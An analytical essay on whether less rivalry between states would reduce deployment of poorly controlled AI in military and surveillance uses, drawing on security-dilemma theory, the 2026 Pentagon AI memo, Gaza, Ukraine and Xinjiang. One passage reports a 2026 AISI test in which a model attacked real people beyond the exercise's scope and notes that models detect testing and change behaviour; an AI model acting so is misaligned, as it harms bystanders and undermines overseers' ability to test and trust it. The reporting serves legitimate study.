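# Whether less competition between states would mean fewer poorly controlled AI systems in dangerous uses

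## What the claim says

Armed forces use AI to pick out targets, steer drones, defend computer networks and sift intelligence, and rival states are adding such uses at the same time. Many writers on international security argue that this rivalry makes AI more dangerous because each state deploys systems before it can control them. If they are right, there should be fewer poorly controlled systems in dangerous uses if states competed less.

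Most of the argument is about the decision to field a system now or test it for longer. For example, a defence ministry might have an autonomous air-defence system that performs well in trials, but its engineers want another year to test it. A rival state is building something similar and may field it first.

Deployment means putting a system to real use, so fielding the system counts, but researching, building and testing it do not. Competition pressure is the push to act sooner because one expects a rival to gain an advantage otherwise. It depends on what the ministry expects, so a rival that is doing very little can still cause a lot of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but warn that it may feel compelled to start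 if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

A dangerous application is a use in which failure could kill many people, start or widen a war, or be impossible to reverse. Air defence qualifies because the system might shoot down an airliner, but a program that schedules lorry repairs does not, even if it fails often. An AI system is poorly controlled if its operators cannot reliably predict, direct, correct or stop what it does. The claim covers only poorly controlled AI that is deployed in a dangerous application. It excludes a lethal weapon that does exactly what its crew tells it to, even though such a weapon may be terrible.

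### How control fails

Operators lose control of systems for different reasons, and an extra year of testing helps with some of them far more than with others.

The most obvious kind of poor control is unreliability. The system works on most days but fails on others, for example in fog or against a decoy that nobody had tried. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, called deep neural networks immature on reliability, maintainability and ease of debugging. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) cites that assessment to explain why militaries would struggle to field them safely. The networks have improved greatly since then, but the remedy is still to run the system under realistic conditions until the failures turn up.

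Systems can also behave in ways their operators could not have foreseen, even when every part works as designed. Scharre gives the example of high-speed trading programs, which have contributed to "flash crashes", sudden price swings that no trader intended. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. Two opposing air-defence networks might set each other off in a similar way, but neither state can test its network against its rival's beforehand, and no regulator has authority over both states to impose a circuit breaker.

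A system may also be poorly controlled because it pursues aims its operators did not intend. Rendall and colleagues trace this problem to training. Developers reward a system for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, and the difference may show only after training.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what this looks like. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took actions beyond the intended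 scope. The conditions were permissive, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

In its first report, in August, AISI could not say whether the model knew that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on grounds the investigators judged invalid, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other developers.

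The model failed to stay within its limits, and AISI counts staying within them as part of acting as intended. This is weaker than proof of a hidden goal. The failure also occurred in a test, without pressure from a rival state, so it shows that the problem of control is real but is not evidence about whether rivalry makes it worse.

Less pressure would give a ministry more time to test a system, but how much that improves control depends on what is wrong with the system. Another year of trials should expose a good deal of unreliability, but less of what happens when the system first meets an enemy's system. The trials may miss unintended aims altogether because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier models can frequently detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. So even a ministry that is under no pressure and takes the full year could still field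 a poorly controlled system.

### Why a rival changes the decision

The security dilemma is the standard account of why cautious states alarm each other. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond, even if neither wants a fight. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size inevitably threatened any state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with explaining how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

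Jervis describes the problem with two simple games that fit the ministry's choice well. Each state either tests its AI system for another year or fields it now. The table ranks the four outcomes from the ministry's point of view, with 1 as the best.

| Ministry | Rival | Rank in the Stag Hunt | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 1 | 2 |
| Fields | Tests | 2 | 1 |
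| Fields | Fields | 3 | 3 |
| Tests | Fields | 4 | 4 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that the states play only once, fielding is better whatever the rival does, so both field, and both do worse than if both had tested. In the Stag Hunt both would rather test, and the only obstacle is doubt about the other. How much doubt it takes can be worked out. Let *p* be the chance, in the ministry's estimate, that the rival will test. Let *a* be the value of both testing, *b* of fielding while the rival tests, *c* of both fielding, and *d* of testing while the rival fields. Testing is the better choice when

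*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)].

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have the made-up values 4, 3, 2 and 0, the ministry should test only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to test as well. If a late start would hurt less, so that *d* rises from 0 to 1.5, the threshold drops to one-third. The ministry can then wait on much weaker assurances, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before. This is the arithmetic behind Jervis's point that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

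Scharre notes that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment and firm control over their own units. This suggests that the Stag Hunt describes military AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, at least for systems likely to backfire on their owners. The Prisoner's Dilemma would apply if a state expected to gain a decisive advantage by fielding a system first, and writers who expect superintelligence to give its owner global dominance tend to reason this way.

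Technology also affects the dilemma. According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition poorly. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

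Scharre separates two ways in which competition between states could make military AI less safe. The first is through speed in battle. If one side lets machines decide because they are faster, the other may feel forced to follow, until weapons on both sides act faster than their commanders can. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond to an enemy whose machines decided faster, even if they decided badly. A state in this race gives up human control on purpose, to keep up with its rival.

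The other concerns speed of fielding and is usually called a race to the bottom, a process in which each side lowers its precautions because the other does or may. The ministry can drop its year of testing because it suspects that the rival has done so. The rival, even if it had not, then sees a new system in service early and has reason to drop its own testing. This does not require an arms race in the strict sense, which scholars usually define by abnormally fast growth in military spending. Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI spending was far below that level, but he still thought the risk to testing was real.

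### How the pressure can fall

Rivals can agree to limits. If both states commit to the year of testing and each can check on the other, neither has to fear falling behind by keeping its word. For AI, this verification is the hard part. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even with inspections, a state has to worry about who will lead its rival later. The understanding that the United States and China reached in November 2026 is the latest to raise the question of what an agreement between rivals can do.

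The rival can also weaken or disappear, through economic collapse, defeat or a change of regime. The ministry then has no rival that could overtake it. But it has promised nothing, so the pressure can return immediately if a new rival appears.

The remaining route is a secure lead, an advantage large enough that a state could slow down without being overtaken. In the arithmetic above, this is a rise in *d*. Jervis says states with such a margin of time and error can wait and see what others do. He cites the Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while. The programme's advocates thought a temporary Soviet lead would be catastrophic. Some supporters of racing have proposed a strategy for AI based on this idea, in which a state gets far enough ahead and then uses part of its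 lead to work on safety.

Of these routes, a working agreement relieves the pressure on both states, while a secure lead relieves it for the leader and may increase it for everyone else. As Jervis observes, a state that makes itself invulnerable by becoming stronger than the rest gives them reason to arm. If the leader tests patiently while three frightened followers cut corners, the world could end up with more poorly controlled AI than before.

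### Three links

The claim that less competition between states would mean fewer poorly controlled AI systems in dangerous uses combines three claims: rivalry increases unsafe deployment, unsafe deployment falls when rivalry falls, and an agreement can reduce rivalry. Writers often argue for the first and then recommend a treaty, as if the other two followed from it.

Even if rivalry between states increases the deployment of poorly controlled AI systems, reducing rivalry might not reduce deployment by much. Rivalry could contribute to every premature deployment on record and still be necessary to few of them, because most would have happened without it for other reasons.

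The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Scharre reports that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. No foreign competitor appears in the account, and the Soviet Union had dissolved more than eight years earlier. Scharre suggests that without competition militaries might manage the risks of fielding AI more or less satisfactorily, but the Osprey, his best example of skipped tests, gives some reason to doubt this.

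Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 military AI programmes skip tests while a rival is advancing. Eight of them would have run the tests if they hadn't feared the rival. The other 12 would have skipped them anyway because of a budget deadline or an ambitious contractor. Ending the rivalry would change the decision in only eight programmes, yet officials in all 20 could sincerely say they were hurrying because of the rival. Such statements, including any in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, are evidence that rivalry contributes, but they can't show how many programmes would run the tests without it. How much a policy of easing competition would achieve depends on that number.

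A state that fielded a system only because of rivalry may keep it after the rivalry ends, because by then the system has trained crews, a maintenance contract and a place in the war plans. Even if rivalry disappeared entirely, new deployments could slow while the number of systems already in use stayed the same. A fair test of the claim has to measure both the number of systems in use and the rate at which new ones are deployed.

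The claim that agreements reduce deployment also needs its own evidence. States may sign limits on things they had already lost interest in, so a later fall in deployment would not be due to the agreement. They may also keep to the limits but compete over something the agreement doesn't cover, a pattern known as displacement. A fall in deployment after one rival collapses is weak evidence about what a treaty would do while both rivals remain.

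## The case that rivalry makes states deploy too early

The argument that rivalry makes states deploy AI too early has four premises: using a system early may bring an advantage, testing it takes time, others bear part of the harm if it fails, and each side expects the other not to wait. Few writers defend all four, so a reader has to combine several writers' work to get the full case.

### How the argument works

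Rivalry can push states to deploy a system early even if the advantage it offers isn't real. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held in 2017 with nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers. One of their main examples is software that tracks mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China rely on to survive a first strike. Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In RAND's model, an attacker would need three of the larger Trident warheads, each with a ten-minute flight, to cover a single launcher. But being able to destroy a rival's launchers would be so valuable that a state might pursue a tracker anyway, and the rival might panic about one that only seems to work. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly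 works could be more dangerous than one that does.

Workshop participants also agreed that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something possible, which Geist and Lohn call the break-in period. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely then, and become less so as the technology matures. A state at peace may be able to wait until this period has passed. Its engineers keep improving the system after the armed forces could first have used it, and its officers learn where it fails. Eventually the system may make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A state that fears a rival cuts this wait short or skips it.

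That was the judgement of three small groups of experts, and nobody has measured how long a break-in period for military AI lasts. But there is a psychological reason to believe it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot air-defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. If Horowitz is right, waiting improves the crew's judgement as well as the machine.

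Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American military would sometimes lose control of what it created. The report, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that staying ahead of every adversary would not prevent this, because superiority helps to deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to states that probably have lower safety standards, and their accidents could harm the United States too.

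Suppose fielding an AI system early is worth 10 units to a state, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that does 150 units of harm, half of it to other countries. The expected harm is 15 units, more than the benefit. But the state bears only 7.5 of those units, so it will field the system if it considers only its own interests.

A state without competitors would make the same choice in this calculation, so harm to others explains some reckless deployment but not why rivalry should add to it. Rivalry can raise the 10, because an early start is worth more if someone else might get there first. It can also make a state care less about harm to the other side, an effect that some formal models include.

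A ministry in a hurry might try to make up for missing tests with a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does. Danzig thought this safeguard offered little benefit, and less as time went on. *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018) gives the example of a coding error that makes the software confuse training ammunition with live rounds. The officer in charge will discover the error only after giving the order to fire.

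The last premise concerns what each side expects of the other. Scharre, the most influential writer on this point, denies that there is an arms race at all. In *Killer Apps* (2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, rather than falling behind. Two years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he supported his denial with an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. The definition he used requires total military spending to grow by more than 10% a year.

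Those figures are old, but Scharre's warning doesn't depend on them, because it is about what states believe. His historical example is poison gas. Germany was interested in chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared what France was developing. Both sides ended up with a weapon that added to their soldiers' suffering and gave neither a significant advantage. Scharre asked governments to stop talking about an AI arms race because such talk might tempt other states to take shortcuts.

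### Would armed forces really field systems that don't work?

Horowitz objects to much of this on the grounds that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with large safety flaws is a bad weapon, whatever the rival is doing, and commanders are especially reluctant to give up control of nuclear forces. He also points out that a race to the bottom requires particular technological conditions. If AI improves slowly, commanders will think it unready and not use it, while if it improves quickly, it may be reliable by the time they field it. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is impressive enough to tempt them but still has serious faults.

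Scharre replies, in effect, that armed forces accept a lot of accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the US forces in that period. A slow bureaucracy also doesn't guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice".

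These examples show that armed forces can be careless with expensive equipment. They are much weaker evidence about rivalry, because Scharre doesn't trace the F-35 decision to a foreign competitor. A narrower form of Horowitz's objection therefore still holds. Commanders will usually want a working system, so anyone who blames rivalry for early deployment has to show that fear of a rival makes commanders accept a less reliable system than they otherwise would.

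### Losing control of superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to systems far more capable than any that armed forces use today. They assume that building very advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. A race would therefore leave less time to work out how to get AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. It would also draw money and people away from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

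They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", to explain why a government might accept such a risk. Officials who believe falling behind would be unacceptable might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their own AI.

The third premise changes with superintelligence, because a state that loses control of one suffers along with everyone else. When a faulty air-defence system shoots down another country's airliner, by contrast, most of the harm falls abroad. Rendall and colleagues add that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control either. That should make restraint easier than it is with ordinary weapons, since few governments mind if a rival's drones fail. A state would race only if it thought defeat was almost as bad as catastrophe or if it underestimated the danger, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers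 to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

The "unilateralist's curse" arises when several parties can each act alone, so the least cautious one decides the outcome for all of them. Suppose five states could each launch a dangerous system, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This risk rises with the number of states and does not depend on hostility between them. Less competition would therefore not reduce it unless each state also let the others' objections stop a launch.

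### What the Pentagon wrote in January 2026

So far this is reasoning about what officials would probably do. The best document showing what some of them actually think is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Defense Department, issued on 9 January 2026. In this memo Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told senior commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

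Hegseth set deadlines for this. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" had six months to give a first demonstration with their intended users. Each military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow. The Pentagon's AI office had to set measures of how fast the seven projects deployed and report on them monthly. It also had to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, but the public text contains no similar order to count failures.

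Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which places testing itself among the obstacles, rather than just whatever slows testers down. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" gained the authority to waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and officials were to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

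Some of the projects involve dangerous uses. One is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. For systems like these, 30 days is very little time for a break-in period.

The memo is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leadership accepted, at least on paper, the exchange of safety for speed that Scharre had warned about, but it is not evidence that any programme has skipped a test. Hegseth also did not define "alignment". Elsewhere in the memo he objected to models with "ideological 'tuning'", so he may have had something milder in mind than an AI system that works against its operators.

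The rival's role is also less clear than the talk of a race suggests. Hegseth referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy", but the public text names no country (there is also a classified annex). He attributed the race to the accelerating pace of innovation in America's private sector. If that is the main reason for the hurry, an agreement with China would do little to reduce it, because American companies would keep releasing new models every few months.

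Rivalry with China predates 2026. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* records that the US Air Force's acquisition chief warned of a "digital arms race with China" in 2020. Yet in May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, ordered a new framework for testing AI, with real-time monitoring of how systems performed. The rivalry may have grown since then, but the technology has also improved enormously and different people are in charge. At the very least, competition with China didn't force the United States to adopt one particular policy on testing.

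### Russia and China

Russian and Chinese leaders have also described AI as a contest. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in the same year China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. These statements are weaker evidence than Hegseth's memo because they are about leading in AI, and a government can want to lead while still testing thoroughly.

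Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" built almost the entire story of such a race. This does not show how the Chinese armed forces treat drones or targeting software, which a state can want without any interest in superintelligence.

In November 2015, Russian state television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge thermonuclear warhead. Russia would launch it from the Arctic to strike the American coast, and it would need some autonomy on the way because communication under water is difficult. Geist and Lohn trace the project to Russian fears that the United States could destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces and shoot down the rest. Horowitz notes that it is still disputed whether the weapon,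 now called Poseidon, exists and how close it is to deployment. The project is still a strong example of motive, because Russia would have little reason to want the weapon without an American threat to its missiles.

### Motive or pretext?

People who want a bigger budget or fewer rules have a reason to mention a rival. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) accuse the technology industry of doing this in *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest firms. In the chapter *AI Arms Race 2.0*, they argue that since the mid-2010s, the people invoking a race with China have mostly had an interest in the industry and have usually wanted to fend off regulation. Industry advocates used the argument against a federal data protection law and again against antitrust reforms in 2022. OpenAI has also argued that national security requires a broad right to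 train AI on copyrighted work.

The same firms can be less keen on the race when it costs them money. Nvidia and Oracle objected strongly to limits on chip exports, which the Biden administration had justified partly as a way to hold China back. They could reply that selling chips abroad keeps American technology dominant. Still, an argument about national security deserves some suspicion when it repeatedly favors the speaker's commercial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case about the industry's pursuit of military partnerships and lighter regulation.

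Most of that evidence concerns companies, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also address military use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI developers use a "purported" arms race to replace established safety engineering with vaguer tests, and that the military then adopts systems that only look safe.

Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and a design target 10,000 times stricter. So safety standards don't automatically fall when a state has a dangerous rival. But Starr was setting limits for power stations, and a delay in opening one would hardly have exposed the United States to attack. The example would be stronger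 evidence if it came from the weapons programmes, where the pressure to hurry was greatest.

A pretext can also become a motive if a company exaggerates the Chinese threat to win a contract and an official who believes the company then cuts a testing programme out of fear. Rendall and colleagues allow that some people who promote the race probably believe in it, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately. If AI Now is right about where the story came from, rivalry could still be causing harm, but the remedy would be different. Better intelligence about China might calm a frightened official without any treaty, but neither intelligence nor a treaty would do much about an official who never believed in the race and just wanted to be rid of the testing rules.

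Private records are more useful than public statements for telling these officials apart, because both kinds would say the same thing in public. If the rival dominates speeches and budget requests but hardly appears in the internal papers on whether a system is ready, it is probably a pretext. Officials' reactions to new intelligence should also help. Those who really fear a rival would probably restore some of the cancelled tests when analysts conclude that it is further behind than previously thought.

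Another clue is whether a government makes sacrifices for the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. It is odd for a government to accept imperfectly aligned AI in its own forces to move faster while letting its rival buy the chips needed to catch up. Commercial lobbying may explain this better than military strategy.

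Fear of a rival should produce the most haste where a rival's progress is dangerous, as in air defence or targeting, and the January memo allows a rough check of this. Two of its seven Pace-Setting Projects, however, would give AI tools to the department's three million staff and automate its office work, and the 30-day target for new models covers the whole department. That looks more like a general campaign against bureaucracy than a response to any particular foreign weapon, although Hegseth would presumably say that an efficient department fights better.

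Comparing states gives more support to the case against rivalry. Horowitz expects governments that are confident of surviving a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and less confident ones to take more. The little evidence available fits this. In 2016 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command said he planned to keep a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, and in 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. Russia, which feels weaker, has shown more interest in nuclear weapons without crews. But Russia is also an autocracy, and Horowitz notes that autocratic governments often distrust their own armed forces, which could be a reason to automate even with no rival abroad. Two countries aren't enough to tell whether insecurity about rivals or distrust of the armed forces explains the difference.

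The most useful evidence may be in the files of the Barrier Removal Board. Records showing which system each waiver covered, and what intelligence analysts believed about foreign competitors at the time, would allow a direct test. Fear of a rival was probably a real cause if the waivers went mainly to systems that the rival was about to match, and probably an excuse if they went to whichever programmes were late or over budget.

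## The case that rivalry is not the main cause

Even officials who sincerely fear a rival usually have other reasons to field a system, and some of those reasons would remain if the rival were gone. One objection to blaming rivalry is that most of the same systems would have been used anyway because of battlefield need, a shortage of soldiers, cost, profit or a wish to control the population. Horowitz raises a separate objection, that armed forces hold back unreliable weapons regardless of what a rival is doing.

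Both arguments imply that easing rivalry would achieve little, but they are hard to reconcile. If states have so many other motives, they should be deploying plenty of poorly controlled AI even without rivals, but if armed forces insist on control, they should be deploying very little. Someone could hold both views only by applying them to different states or different kinds of system.

### Fighting an enemy and racing a competitor

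A defence ministry at peace that spends another year testing an AI air-defence system risks falling behind its competitors. That pressure depends on what the competitors are building, so an agreement to slow down could relieve it. In wartime, the same delay means losing whatever people and equipment the system would have saved that year. Those losses occur even if the enemy has no AI, so the pressure to deploy the system early lasts as long as the fighting does.

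Governments can feel the threat of attack without being in a technology race. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The threat comes from existing drones, and an understanding with China about future AI would not stop them.

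### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is a good test because Hamas had no comparable AI and no prospect of getting any soon. The Israeli army used one system, the Gospel, to propose buildings to bomb and another, Lavender, to estimate how likely individuals were to belong to an armed group.

Israeli officers have said that AI targeting systems appeal to them mainly because they produce more targets, a reason that does not depend on another state's AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. Lavender met a similar demand after Hamas's attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for the Israeli magazine *+972* and reported that the army had decided to treat even junior militants as targets and that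 its analysts could not investigate so many people by hand. His sources also said their superiors constantly pressed for more targets.

By the same account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved it for wide use about two weeks into the war, after a check of a few hundred names suggested it was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, around 3,700 people on the list would have been mistakes by the army's own standard. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied having any AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one, and said its software was only a tool for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

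It is debatable whether Lavender was poorly controlled. If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew roughly what the error rate was and accepted it, so mistaken confidence doesn't explain much. Officers could also have ignored the system or switched it off. But they could not reliably catch its mistakes in 20 seconds, and nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. Test results would make the question easier to judge, but the AI Now Institute points out that the public has seen no evaluations of either system.

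The Israeli army would probably have wanted its target lists just as much if Iran had given up AI altogether, even though Israel regards Iran as a dangerous competitor. A defender of the rivalry argument could also point to the arms market, since AI Now notes that Israeli start-ups want to export AI weapons as "battle-tested", but that is a commercial motive.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is harder to classify because both sides keep adapting to each other's technology. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines but people still flew most of them by remote control.

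Remotely piloted drones are vulnerable to jamming because they receive commands and send video by radio, and a jammer can drown out both with noise. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare an important cause. One remedy is software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight and steers the drone to a target the pilot has picked on the screen, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

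The drawback is that the pilot can't call the drone off once the link is lost. Some drones also choose the target. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was using one of these, the V2U. Neither army publishes how often its software picks the wrong target. Bondar's figures don't measure this either, because a drone that hits what it aimed at may still have chosen the wrong target.

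Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so it is hard to spare a trained pilot for every drone. Money matters too. Scharre points out that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, which sank and damaged warships worth hundreds of millions and effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet.

The war in Ukraine is rivalry in the everyday sense, but the push towards autonomy there comes largely from jammers, which need no AI. Even if Russia signed and kept to a strict treaty on AI weapons, Ukraine would still need drones that work without a radio link. Autonomy is one way to meet that need. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers don't affect and which leave the pilot in control. A lasting peace would remove most of the urgency. The Ukrainian case therefore supports the broad idea that states in less conflict would hurry less, but it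 gives little support to the narrower idea that an agreement about AI would slow them down.

Most of these drones also carry too little explosive for one failure to kill many people, so they are a borderline case of a dangerous application. But over the next several decades, Scharre expects swarms of thousands of networked drones that react to the enemy together, faster than any person could direct them, and a failure in such a swarm could be very large.

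### Surveillance at home

Governments also use AI on people who cannot compete with them. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine personal records and flag people for investigation. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention.

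The Chinese government describes its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that officers were investigating people for ordinary behavior such as using too much electricity. Nobody outside the government knows the error rate of the platform behind the app, and an error is hard to define when high electricity use is grounds for suspicion.

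The case is strong evidence that a state will deploy harmful AI on a huge scale without a foreign competitor. It is weaker evidence about poorly controlled AI because, as far as anyone can tell, the platform did roughly what the authorities wanted. Such surveillance would count as poorly controlled if officials could no longer tell why it flagged people or could not correct its mistakes. The secrecy around it makes either possibility hard to rule out.

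Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 75 countries, out of 176, that were using AI for surveillance in 2019, including China and about half of the advanced democracies. Most of the 75 were not contenders for leadership in AI, so a race between the leaders can't be the main reason they used it.

### Careers, contracts and misplaced trust

Rivalry and other motives can also shape the same system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, an intelligence system meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of leaders. The Soviets wanted it because they feared a rival. But Scharre told Rodriguez that the KGB judged its agents on how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with bogus reports. Less fear of the United States might have kept the Soviets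 from building VRYAN, but it would not have fixed the incentives that made it unreliable.

Contractors have an interest in selling a system before a competitor does, and agencies in showing results before the next budget. The V-22's missed tests fit this pattern. Overconfidence matters too. Scharre gives the example of the early Tesla Autopilot, which drivers trusted too much, leading to fatal accidents. A government could likewise trust a weapon too much even if it had no rival.

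If these other motives dominate, an end to competition between the United States and China would leave most current deployments in place. Israel would still want its target lists, Ukraine would still need drones that fly through jamming, and the police in Xinjiang would keep using their systems. Deployment would be most likely to slow for systems whose value lies in matching another major power's forces, such as software to track its nuclear launchers. There are probably far fewer of these, but they are the most likely to start or widen a major war, so even a small fall in the number of deployments could greatly reduce the danger.

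### Why armed forces want control

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, before most of the current talk of an AI race. Scharre led the team that wrote it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The possible causes listed in the directive include human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking.

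The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, but Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that its core was unchanged. The directive sets up a review process rather than a ban on autonomous weapons, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) says in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still has no clear definition. Tan (2026) makes a similar complaint about the term "autonomous weapons" in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

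The rules are now under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days. That made it due in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. There was still no public report of it in early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

Trump's memorandum supports the objection well, even though it was meant to speed up adoption. He told national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and a system that met all four standards would not be poorly controlled. He defined a reliable system as one that performs as required without failure, and a robust system as one that keeps working outside its intended conditions. A system is steerable if its internal behaviour can be shaped towards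 chosen objectives, and controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action.

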